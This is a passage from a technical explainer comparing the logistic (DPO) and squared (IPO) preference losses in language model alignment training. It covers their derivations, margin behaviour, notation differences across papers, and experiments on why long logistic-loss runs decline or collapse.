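# Stability of logistic and squared preference losses in language model alignment training

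## What do the logistic and squared losses ask a model to learn?

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons. In each comparison, a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Direct methods turn each comparison into a term of a loss function and adjust the model's parameters to lower that loss, as in supervised learning. The two best-known such losses are the logistic loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and the squared loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). They use the same data and nearly the same theory, but long training runs with them can end very differently. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) trained the same summarisation model with each loss. With the logistic loss, the summaries improved at first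 and then became much worse, while with the squared loss they improved and stayed better.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over answers. Researchers call the model in this role the policy. Whole-answer probabilities are tiny, so the formulas use their natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. When a log probability rises by one nat, the probability is multiplied by about 2.7.

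After pretraining a model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on demonstrations of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then train it on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the Reddit TL;DR collection, for example, the prompt is a forum post and the answers are summaries. The collection contains 64,000 human preferences, according to *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023).

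A comparison records which answer won, not by how much. To get from wins to a scale, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, follow earlier work and assume the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward r, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the gap between two rewards:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

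Equal rewards give a win probability P of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. No finite gap gives 100%. Equivalently, the reward gap equals the log-odds of a win, ln(P/(1 − P)).

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses this model in two steps. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the comparisons. They then train the policy to maximise

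average reward − beta × KL(policy, reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. The KL divergence is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over answers that the policy produces, and it grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Beta sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and because without it the policy could end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

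DPO removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, by a change of variables. The penalised objective has an exact solution, known before DPO:

best policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

Here Z is the sum that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to one. Nobody can compute it for real text, since it runs over every possible answer. But Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the reward instead:

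r(y) = beta × log(best policy(y) / reference(y)) + beta × log Z

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers are to the same prompt, so they have the same Z, which cancels. The difference can then be computed using only log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model. One can therefore fit the Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons by adjusting the policy directly, using the policy itself as the reward model.

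### The margin and the two losses

The quantity that survives the cancellation, apart from the factor beta, is the margin:

z = log(policy(chosen)/reference(chosen)) − log(policy(rejected)/reference(rejected))

The margin z measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one since preference training began. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −118, and after some training the policy gives them −117 and −125. The chosen answer has gained 3 nats and the rejected one has lost 7, so z = 10, and the odds between the two have shifted by a factor of about 22,000. Spread over fifty tokens, z = 10 is only a fifth of a nat per token. Some methods divide the policy's probabilities by a uniform distribution instead of the reference model's, which is equivalent to not dividing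 at all. The distribution in the denominator is called the base policy.

In terms of z, the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice is 1/(1 + exp(−beta z)). The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

logistic loss = log(1 + exp(−beta z))

The squared loss comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They kept the KL penalty but replaced the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit, by the plain probability of winning, which has one. The result, in the form that Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, use to compare such losses, is

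squared loss = (beta z − 1)²

The logistic loss keeps falling as z grows. The squared loss is zero at z = 1/beta, its target margin, and rises on both sides. (The hinge loss of SLiC-HF falls in a straight line up to a target and is flat beyond it; Zhao and colleagues leave the reference model out of the margin and add a cross-entropy term to keep the policy near the fine-tuned model.)

For a single pair, the gradient of each loss is a number times the same vector, which is the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability minus that of the rejected answer's. The gradients differ only in this number, which is beta times the slope of the loss with respect to beta z. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of their method without this number could make the language model degenerate.

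Writing u for beta z, the derivatives are:

- logistic slope: −1/(1 + exp(u)); logistic curvature: exp(u)/(1 + exp(u))²
- squared slope: 2(u − 1); squared curvature: 2

The table gives their values at beta = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. The last row uses the average margin that Agarwal and colleagues measured in the final batch of their logistic run.

| Margin z (nats) | beta z | Logistic slope | Logistic curvature | Squared slope | Squared curvature |
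|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.27 | 0.20 | 0 | 2 |
| 73.2 | 7.32 | −0.00066 | 0.00066 | +12.6 | 2 |

A negative slope means that a training step on this pair widens the margin. At 10 nats the squared loss has zero slope, while the logistic loss still has about half of its initial slope. At 73.2 nats the logistic slope is less than a seven-hundredth of its initial value but still negative. The squared loss has a large positive slope at that margin, so a training step would narrow the margin by lowering the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The absolute sizes matter less, because multiplying a loss by a constant changes them all without moving its minimum, and optimisers such as Adam and RMSprop cancel most of that constant. The derivatives with respect to z are the slopes multiplied by beta and the curvatures multiplied by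 beta squared.

Early in training the two losses behave almost alike. Tang and colleagues expand a general loss around z = 0 and keep the linear and quadratic terms. The linear term rewards a larger margin and the quadratic term penalises the square of the margin, so together they have the shape of a squared loss. The penalty's strength relative to the reward is beta times the ratio of curvature to slope at zero. That ratio is 1 for the squared loss and one half for the logistic loss (first row of the table), so a logistic loss at beta = 0.1 starts out like a squared loss at beta = 0.05, with a target of 20 nats. The approximation is still close at 10 nats, where it gives a logistic slope of −0.25 against a true value of −0.27, but at 73.2 nats it gives +1.33, which has the wrong sign. Any practical difference between the two losses must therefore come from large margins or from this factor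 of two in beta.

### The best margin when raters disagree

Raters often disagree. Let p be the fraction of labels that favour answer a over answer b, and let z now be the margin of a over b. With the labels in that proportion, the average logistic loss is

p × log(1 + exp(−u)) + (1 − p) × log(1 + exp(u))

Its derivative simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−u)) − p. Setting this to zero makes the Bradley-Terry probability equal to p, which gives u = ln(p/(1 − p)), or

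best logistic margin = ln(p/(1 − p)) / beta

For the squared loss the average is p(u − 1)² + (1 − p)(u + 1)², with derivative 2(u − (2p − 1)), so

best squared margin = (2p − 1) / beta

Agarwal and colleagues state both results, without the beta, as examples of "proper" losses, whose minimum depends only on p. At beta = 0.1 they come to:

| Share of labels for a | Best logistic margin (nats) | Best squared margin (nats) |
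|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11 | 5 |
| 90% | 22 | 8 |
| 99% | 46 | 9.8 |
| 100% | infinite | 10 |

Near an even split, the logistic optimum is again about twice the squared one. The gap widens as agreement approaches 100%. Going from 90% to 99% agreement adds 24 nats to the logistic optimum and less than 2 to the squared one. At 100%, the logistic loss has no finite optimum, whatever the value of beta, and Azar and colleagues start their case against DPO from this problem. The later *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has to exclude such deterministic preferences because its results need log-odds with a finite mean square.

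The bottom row is the usual case, because most pairs in a preference dataset carry a single label, and a single label is always unanimous. Even with three independent raters and a true preference of 80%, all three would pick the better answer about half the time. However, a network shares its parameters across all pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can act like a p below 1. The formula doesn't show how much this weakens the push toward infinity in practice.

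With one label per pair, the squared loss instead sets the same target for every pair in the dataset, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out. A pair in which one answer is barely better gets the same 10-nat target as a pair in which one answer is nonsense, so the training signal is too strong for the first pair and too weak for the second.

The margin of a over c must equal the margin of a over b plus that of b over c, but the best margins for the separate pairs may not satisfy this. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, 9 × 9 = 81, so a beats c 98.8% of the time. The best logistic margins are then 22, 22 and 44 nats, which add up exactly. The best squared margins are 8, 8 and 9.8 nats, which do not add up. If all three pairs count equally, the squared loss has its minimum at a compromise of 5.9, 5.9 and 11.8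 nats. Azar and colleagues give the general rule that the squared loss makes the margin between two answers proportional to the difference between their average win rates against the answers in the data. This is a sensible target, but it differs from the Bradley-Terry reward.

The logistic loss is the natural choice if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The squared loss recovers a true reward pair by pair only if the probability of a win increases linearly with the reward gap, which cannot hold for large enough gaps because the probability would exceed 100%. Agarwal and colleagues, who favour the squared loss for other reasons, concede that this linear model is less realistic than Bradley-Terry. Real preferences need not follow either model. For the logistic loss, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* isolates the error caused by violations of Bradley-Terry,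 which it calls "triangle-curl", and shows that under some boundedness conditions a larger network cannot remove it.

### Translating the notations

Papers define the squared loss in several incompatible ways, so a reader who carries a value of beta from one paper to another can easily be off by a factor of two or invert the dependence on beta.

Azar and colleagues call the coefficient of the KL penalty tau and give the target margin as 1/(2 tau). The 2 appears because they use each labelled pair twice, once in each order. The squared error has its minimum at 1/tau in one order and at zero in the other, so the average of the two has its minimum halfway between. For the squared loss, beta in the notation used here is therefore 2 tau. In the same paper, however, the DPO loss has tau where Rafailov and colleagues have beta. A comparison "at the same tau" therefore compares the logistic loss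 at some beta with the squared loss at twice that beta. With tau = 0.1, the squared target is 5 nats, not 10. *Margin Adaptive DPO* keeps this convention but renames tau as beta, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) renames it lambda.

Other papers invert the parameter. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, write the target as beta/2, so it grows with beta, although beta has its usual place in their logistic loss. Agarwal and colleagues use (beta z − 1)² in their experiments, but in their overview of methods tau is the target itself. They also write the ideal policy as proportional to the base policy times exp(beta × reward), so a larger beta means a larger departure from the base policy, the opposite of its meaning in DPO.

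| Work | Target margin as printed | Value of beta in the form (beta z − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1/beta | beta |
| Agarwal and colleagues, experiments | 1/beta | beta |
| Agarwal and colleagues, overview of methods | tau | 1/tau |
| Azar and colleagues | 1/(2 tau) | 2 tau |
| *Margin Adaptive DPO* | 1/(2 beta) | 2 beta |
| *Explicit Preference Optimization* | 1/(2 lambda) | 2 lambda |
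| Mohri and Zhong | beta/2 | 2/beta |

### Only the difference counts

Both losses depend only on z. In the earlier example, the log-probability of the chosen answer rose from −120 to −117 and that of the rejected answer fell from −118 to −125. If they had instead fallen to −150 and −158, the margin would still be 10 nats. The squared loss would still be zero and the logistic loss would be unchanged, even though the chosen answer's log-probability would be 30 nats lower than at the start. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) state in *ECHO* that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves a ranking loss unchanged. The same is true of the squared loss, because it also depends only on the difference between the scores.

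This freedom comes from the same cancellation that made DPO possible. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy, so for their purposes the constant is harmless. The requirement that the policy's probabilities sum to one fixes the constant, but that requirement covers every possible answer, and a preference dataset typically contains only two per prompt.

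Azar and colleagues give a small example in an appendix with three possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the data compare only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio between the first two probabilities and leaves the third unconstrained. For the squared loss with beta = 1 and unanimous labels, the best ratio is about 2.7 to 1. A policy with probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0% reaches the minimum, but so does one with 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%, which nearly always produces the answer that no rater has seen. The logistic loss is also equal for these two policies. Azar and colleagues prove that the squared loss has a single best policy when the data cover every answer the reference model can produce, but no dataset of real text comes close to that coverage.

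The losses differ from the objective that inspired them in the same way. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicitly built into DPO through the reference model, which is correct at the exact optimum with full coverage. During training, however, the KL divergence averages over the current policy's answers, whereas the penalty in Tang and colleagues' expansion averages over the pairs in the dataset, so a policy can keep every margin in the data small and still drift far from the reference model on other answers.

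## What happens to each loss in long training runs?

The formulas are not enough to predict what a real network does after thousands of updates on the same data. In an experiment to check a theorem about the curvature of the loss, Agarwal and colleagues continued their summarisation runs long after the summaries had stopped improving. Their abstract calls it "a small empirical study", but it shows the difference between the two losses more clearly than any of the larger relevant studies.

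### Four ways of training one summariser

Agarwal and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR collection. They started with T5 large, a text-to-text network with 770 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on the winning summaries in the dataset. They then trained four versions of this model, one for each combination of loss and base policy. The base policy was either the fine-tuned model itself, which gives DPO and IPO in their usual form, or a uniform policy.

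Each version trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 32 pairs, with beta set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0. The logistic loss did best at 0.1. The squared loss did about equally well at all three values, and the published curves use 0.5. At regular intervals, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared each version's summaries with the starting model's summaries of the same posts.

All four versions improved quickly at a similar rate and peaked around step 2,000. Both logistic versions then collapsed, while both squared versions stayed near their peak for the rest of the run. Agarwal and colleagues plot the win rates with 95% error bands, but they do not list the win rates in a table or say how many times they repeated each run.

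They also tracked the log-probabilities of the summaries in the preference data. Under the squared loss, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected summaries both fell mildly. Under the logistic loss both fell sharply, and the rejected ones fell faster. The margin therefore kept growing while the model became ever less likely to write either summary. The averages over the last training batch were:

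| Loss | Base policy | Final average margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Starting model | 73.2 |
| Logistic | Uniform | 72.9 |
| Squared | Starting model | 4.7 |
| Squared | Uniform | 4.9 |

At beta = 0.1, the logistic loss for a pair falls from 0.69 at a margin of zero to about 0.0007 at a margin of 73.2 nats. The training loss fell steadily while the summaries got worse, so tracking that loss alone would not have revealed the decline.

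The squared figures are harder to interpret because Agarwal and colleagues do not say which beta they used for these measurements. At beta = 0.5, the target margin is 2 nats, and an average margin of 4.7 would imply an average loss of at least 1.8, which is worse than the loss of 1 before training. The numbers make more sense at beta = 0.1, where the target is 10 nats and conflicting labels would pull the average below it. Whichever beta they used, the squared margins ended at about a fifteenth of the logistic ones.

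The base policy mattered much less than the loss. With the squared loss, using the starting model as the base policy gave slightly but consistently better summaries than using a uniform one. With the logistic loss, the two versions did equally well against the starting model, and both collapsed. Direct comparisons by Gemini slightly favored the uniform version at first and strongly favored the other after about step 5,000. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both versions' summaries were bad by then.

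### How late the collapse comes

The run's 20,000 steps of 32 pairs each add up to 640,000 pairs. Agarwal and colleagues do not state the size of their training set, but Zhao and colleagues count 64,000 preferences in the same collection, which would make the run 10 epochs (passes through the data). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used a curated version with 92,000 pairs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which would make it about 7 epochs.

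| Point in the run | Pairs processed | Epochs, at 92,000 pairs each | Epochs, at 64,000 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 (peak) | 64,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Step 5,000 (logistic runs collapsing) | 160,000 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Step 20,000 (end) | 640,000 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* that DPO training typically lasts one epoch. An ordinary run on this dataset would therefore have ended at or just past the peak, well before step 5,000. The squared loss held its level for another six to nine epochs, far longer than a developer would normally need.

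Counting epochs also understates how much of the training came after the peak. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose linearly over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed constant. When quality peaked, the learning rates of all the steps so far added up to only about 5% of the total for the whole run.

### Other possible causes in the same experiment

The peak comes at the step where the learning rate reaches its full value. This could be a coincidence, or the full rate, which never decayed, may have been too high for the logistic loss to stay near its best point. If so, a gentler schedule might have delayed or prevented the collapse. The schedule alone cannot explain why the two losses behaved differently, because the squared runs used the same one.

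All four runs also included a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.005, so none of them was pure DPO or IPO. The penalty was weak, since a divergence of 20 nats would add only 0.1 to the loss. It didn't prevent the logistic runs from failing, but it may have helped keep the squared runs stable. Because of the penalty, the runs with a uniform base policy still depended on the reference model, which may have made the two base policies look more alike than they are.

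The judge's instructions may also have biased the results. They described Gemini as an expert who "prefers very short and high quality summaries". If the logistic runs drifted towards longer summaries, Gemini would have scored them lower for length as well as for quality, and Agarwal and colleagues do not report the lengths needed to separate these effects. The printed prompt also puts the trained model's summary first, with no mention of swapping the order. A judge that favours one position would shift all four curves in the same direction, so this affects their height more than the differences between them.

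The plotted runs also differ in their effective targets. The logistic loss at beta = 0.1 starts with a target of 20 nats, while the squared run had a target of 2, so the curves compare a loose setting of one loss with a tight setting of the other. This is probably not the main cause of the difference, because the squared loss did about as well at beta = 0.1, with a target of 10 nats. But Agarwal and colleagues tried no squared run as loose as the logistic one, and they don't show the logistic runs at beta = 0.5 and 1.0. At beta = 1, the logistic slope shrinks to its final value in the table of derivatives at about 7 nats, compared with 73 at beta = 0.1. Such a run might have peaked lower and lasted longer, which would matter to someone choosing between the losses.

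Finally, this is one small model on one task with short outputs.

### A gradual decline in larger models

A year earlier, Rafailov and colleagues had run a broader but shorter study on the same data. They trained Pythia models, which are openly available language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At each size they used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses the hinge loss, each with seven values of beta, which controls how far the policy can move from the reference model. Every run lasted one epoch, with a batch size of 128. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset, in random order.

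Across runs with each of the three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. The same pattern appeared within single runs. With loose settings, the models often did best after 25% of the epoch (about 180 steps, or 23,000 pairs) and then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. A win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip between two checkpoints could be noise, but the pattern recurred across model sizes and losses.

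To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from earlier work on reward models:

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a and b are fitted constants, and the win rate stands in for the true reward R. If R is the gain over the starting model, the curve has the same proportions for any positive b. A policy at twice the KL divergence that gives the maximum gain keeps 92% of that gain, one at four times keeps 61%, and one at about 7.4 times keeps none. The formula fits the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fits about as well as the formula, so the data are stronger evidence for a smooth rise and fall than for this particular equation.

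At the same beta, the squared loss (IPO) ended with a lower KL divergence than the other two methods and was less prone to decline. At 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. Some of the lower divergence comes from the factor of two in beta between the squared and logistic losses. A policy that stays close to the reference model also has less opportunity to pass the point where performance peaks. The result favors IPO at ordinary settings, but it does not show that IPO would do better than the other methods at the same distance from the reference model.

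Model size also mattered. Under all three losses, the 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL divergences and began to decline almost immediately. This seems inconsistent with the T5 experiment, where an even smaller model held its gains for many epochs under the squared loss. The extra KL penalty, the range of beta and the different architecture could each explain the difference, and neither study separates their effects.

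Two further results bear on the confounds in the T5 experiment. In tests at 2.8 billion parameters, correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so the decline is not simply a drift towards long summaries. Training statistics also predicted quality poorly. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model ranked the preference pairs had little or no relation to its win rate. For IPO, the relation was weak and arose only because larger models were better at both. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the many policies that fit the same comparisons equally well, some of which favour answers outside the data. They found similar hump-shaped curves with Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, on a dialogue dataset, but ran only DPO and SLiC there, so they did not test the squared loss in that setting.

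### Decline and collapse

The Pythia runs ended after 92,000 pairs, which corresponds to about step 2,900 of the T5 runs. Up to that point, the two studies broadly agree that the logistic loss gives its best results within the first epoch and then starts to do worse. The Pythia runs were too short to test for what happened to the T5 model around step 5,000.

In a gradual decline, or over-optimisation, answer quality falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. The answers are worse than at the peak but may still be better than the starting model's, and a developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint without having lost much. In an abrupt collapse, quality drops far below the peak within a small part of the run. The text may also degenerate (generation collapse), for example into one repeated token. Li and colleagues tabulate the training budget at which each of 17 model lineages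 collapses, if it does.

The logistic T5 runs appear to decline and then collapse, but the evidence is limited. Agarwal and colleagues describe the win rates in the main text as already collapsed at about step 5,000, but in a figure caption as worsening rapidly after that step. They also publish no sample summaries, so a reader can't tell whether the model was producing repeated tokens, fluent nonsense or merely poor summaries.

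An explanation of the slow decline does not necessarily explain the sudden collapse. The formula for the hump has no threshold that would cause a sudden drop, so a policy that followed it would lose its gains smoothly. A loss that prevents collapse could still allow a slow decline, as the squared loss did in the smaller Pythia models.

### Tests on larger models

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO when training needs several epochs, because "DPO degrades after epoch 1; IPO is more stable". Little evidence supports such a general rule. Few studies plot judged quality against training steps for both losses, and no larger-model study discussed here does so for more than two epochs.

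The closest test of larger models came before the T5 experiment. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They tried six values of each loss's main parameter and trained for no more than one epoch. One of the two datasets was UltraFeedback, which has 62,600 general-purpose preference pairs. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

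Performance declined in some of these runs even with the squared loss. For the 7B model on UltraFeedback, the probability of winning fell after about 1,000 steps under both DPO and IPO in runs with very large gaps between chosen and rejected answers. The 35B model behaved similarly on the other dataset. The IPO runs with the largest gaps are presumably those with the largest target margins, so a finite target protects a model only if the target is small enough.

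These runs also help with the question of the learning rate. The table converts the three experiments to the number of pairs processed:

| Experiment | End of warm-up | Quality starts to fall | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, logistic loss | 64,000 | about 64,000 | 640,000 |
| Rafailov and colleagues, loose settings | 19,200 | about 23,000 | 92,000 |
| Shi and colleagues, runs with large gaps | 4,100 | about 32,000 | 62,600 |

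In the T5 and Pythia experiments, quality began to decline at about the time the learning rate reached its maximum. In the Command R runs, the decline began much later, while the learning rate was decaying towards a tenth of its peak. The end of the warm-up therefore can't be a general cause of the decline, although it may have set the timing in the T5 runs.

Among later work, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) comes closest to showing how quality changes during training. It reports win rates on TL;DR over two epochs, using a reward model in place of the true preferences. The paper's own variant of DPO kept improving or stayed flat at later epochs, while the comparison methods stopped improving early. This supports an early peak, but two epochs would barely reach the point where the T5 model collapsed.

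Other studies have found the same difference in margins in models other than T5, but they did not track quality over time. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for 2,000 steps. The DPO margin reached 1,540 nats, while the IPO margin stayed near its target of 5. On six more models from five families, DPO margins grew to between 204 and 629 nats, and IPO margins again stayed close to 5.

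Whether it harms quality is less clear. Xu and colleagues also trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on general preference data and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. DPO, which uses the logistic loss, scored 65.1%, 60.6% and 71.9%. IPO, which uses the squared loss, scored 64.2%, 59.7% and 70.3%. DPO was slightly ahead each time and showed no sign of a collapse. Plain supervised fine-tuning scored 63.1%, 59.8% and 70.3%, so IPO gave essentially no gain over it on two of the three models. These runs were separate from those with the 1,540-nat margin, and they updated only small added matrices instead of the full network, which may have limited the damage.

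Training for several epochs does not always lead to a collapse of probabilities either. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained four models for five or six epochs at a low learning rate. On the dialogue dataset Anthropic-HH, the log-probability of chosen answers changed as follows under DPO:

| Model | Change in chosen log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.2 |
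| LLaMA-7B | −0.1 |

On Pythia-410M, the fall under IPO was only 1.0, so the losses differed much as they did in the T5 experiment. On LLaMA-7B, the logistic loss produced almost no fall for the squared loss to prevent. Two models of the same size differed by 6 nats, which suggests that neither the number of epochs nor the number of parameters is enough to predict the outcome. Mouiche and Bahi do not plot answer quality against training steps for the two losses.

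Lv and colleagues found the reverse of the usual ranking when they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and tested the finished models on mathematics and reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the supervised fine-tuned model scored 32.3%, the DPO model 36.5% and the IPO model 3.7%. On MathQA, which is multiple-choice, the three scored within 1.4 points of each other. The IPO model may therefore have lost more of its ability to write out a usable solution than of its knowledge of mathematics. With only final scores, it is impossible to tell whether its performance declined slowly, collapsed or never improved.

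## Does the logistic loss fail because it never says when to stop?

The usual explanation for why margins keep growing under the logistic loss is that the loss has no finite minimum on a pair whose labels all agree. Azar and colleagues made this argument when they introduced the squared loss, and the long T5 and Pythia runs that appeared later showed the growth it predicts. That result does not show whether the growth also ruins the text.

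### How unanimous labels cancel beta

The exact solution of the penalised objective divides the reward gap between two answers by beta. When the labels are unanimous, the gap is infinite, and dividing it by beta leaves it infinite, however large beta is. The best policy therefore gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, no matter how probable it was under the reference model.

The regularization controlled by beta weakens well before agreement is complete. Azar and colleagues point out that a small increase in a win probability near 100% can raise the log-odds as much as a large increase from 50%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than going from 50% to 90%.

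The older two-step method has the same flaw in principle, because a reward model trained on unanimous labels has no finite best fit either. Azar and colleagues suggest that the flaw doesn't show in ordinary practice because developers regularise the reward network, which keeps the rewards finite and lets the KL penalty balance them. DPO has no separate reward network to regularise.

Their smallest example has two answers, a uniform reference model and raters who always choose the first answer. The DPO optimum gives the first answer a probability of 100% for every value of tau, the penalty coefficient. The squared-loss optimum gives it a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.5/tau)), which is 51% at tau = 10, 62% at tau = 1 and 99.3% at tau = 0.1.

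They then trained tiny policies, each with one adjustable score for each of three answers, on a dataset in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. The DPO policies ended with all the probability on a at every tau. The IPO policies stayed near the uniform reference model when tau was large. For this dataset, the optimum of the squared loss gives a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at tau = 1, and 96.4%, 3.4% and 0.1% at tau = 0.1.

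Another example in the paper is meant to show that if an answer never wins, DPO drives its probability to zero. As printed, the example's dataset contains only "a beats b" and "b beats a", and on those two comparisons both losses would leave a uniform policy unchanged. The first dataset does show the effect, since its answer c never wins and DPO removes it.

### Minimisers that abandon the chosen answers

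In these examples DPO at least ends up with the answer that raters preferred, but with real text it may not. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair, and a policy with a separate parameter for every answer. They prove that the policy reaches the minimum of the logistic loss if and only if, in the limit, the rejected answers have lost all their probability and every chosen answer still has some.

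The probability on the chosen answers can be almost zero. A policy could give each one a probability of one in a trillion and put the rest on gibberish that no rater ever saw. Fisch and colleagues add that beta can slow the approach to such a policy but "cannot alter the final destination". A real network shares its parameters between answers, so it cannot change each answer's probability independently. Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are still closer to practice than they look, because a typical dataset has one or a few labels per pair and a policy can have billions of parameters.

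The theorem allows degenerate policies but doesn't show that training would find one. Fisch and colleagues address this with a bag-of-words model, which scores an answer by its words and ignores their order. They prove that, in this model, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves probability away from the chosen answer and towards strings that repeat the word that most distinguishes that answer from the rejected one. The chosen answer loses probability faster when the two answers are similar.

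A small case shows how this happens. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, all equally likely at first. The chosen answer is "the cat sat" and the rejected answer is "the dog sat". The answers differ in one word, so every step raises the score of "cat" and lowers the score of "dog" by the same amount. The probabilities at three margins are:

| Margin (nats) | "the cat sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|
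| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 96% |

At 2 nats the chosen answer has become slightly more likely, and at 10 nats its probability is close to zero. Both losses move a single pair in the same direction, and the squared loss at beta = 0.1 has a target of 10 nats, so it would stop at the last row of the table, after that drop. At beta = 0.5 it would stop at the second row. The example exaggerates the danger, because 10 nats over three words is much more per word than 10 nats over a fifty-token summary, but it is consistent with the declines that Shi and colleagues saw in IPO runs with very large gaps.

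### How fast the margin grows

An infinite optimum matters only if training gets far enough towards it. The standard result comes from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), in which Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues studied linear classifiers on separable data, where some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. Preference pairs with one label each are separable in this sense if the network can rank all of them correctly at once.

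On such data, the weights grow without bound, but slowly. After t steps of gradient descent, they are approximately a fixed direction multiplied by log t, and the loss falls roughly as 1/t. Doubling the margin reached after a thousand steps takes about a million steps in total. The examples with the smallest margins determine the direction, because the gradients from all the others shrink faster.

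The growth does not hurt a classifier's accuracy. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000, the norm of its last layer grew from 13.6 to 27.5 and its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020) proves a bound on the error for new examples, and this bound also shrinks as training continues if the underlying data are separable with a positive margin.

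Unlike a classifier, a language model samples from its probabilities. A classifier makes the same decision whether its log-odds for two options are 0.4 or 40. A language model with log-odds of 0.4 between two answers produces the first about 60% of the time, and at 40 it almost never produces the second. Separability and growing weights are therefore normal in classification, and become a problem only when the model also has to generate text from the resulting probabilities.

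*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a training loss near zero with worsening evaluations as a reason to choose IPO over DPO. Soudry and colleagues' result also complicates this common diagnosis. If the evaluation is only the logistic loss on held-out pairs, it can get worse while the model ranks those pairs more accurately. Judging answers sampled from the model avoids this ambiguity.

Under gradient descent, however, the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks as the margin grows, so the model should change less as training continues. But the T5 summaries got much worse after the easy gains had been made, when this theory predicts little change.

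### Optimisers that undo the fading

Few developers train language models with plain gradient descent. The most common choice is Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. If all gradients become a hundred times smaller and stay there, the divisor eventually shrinks by the same factor, and the steps return to their former size. Adafactor, which uses less memory than Adam and is often used with T5 models, works on the same principle.

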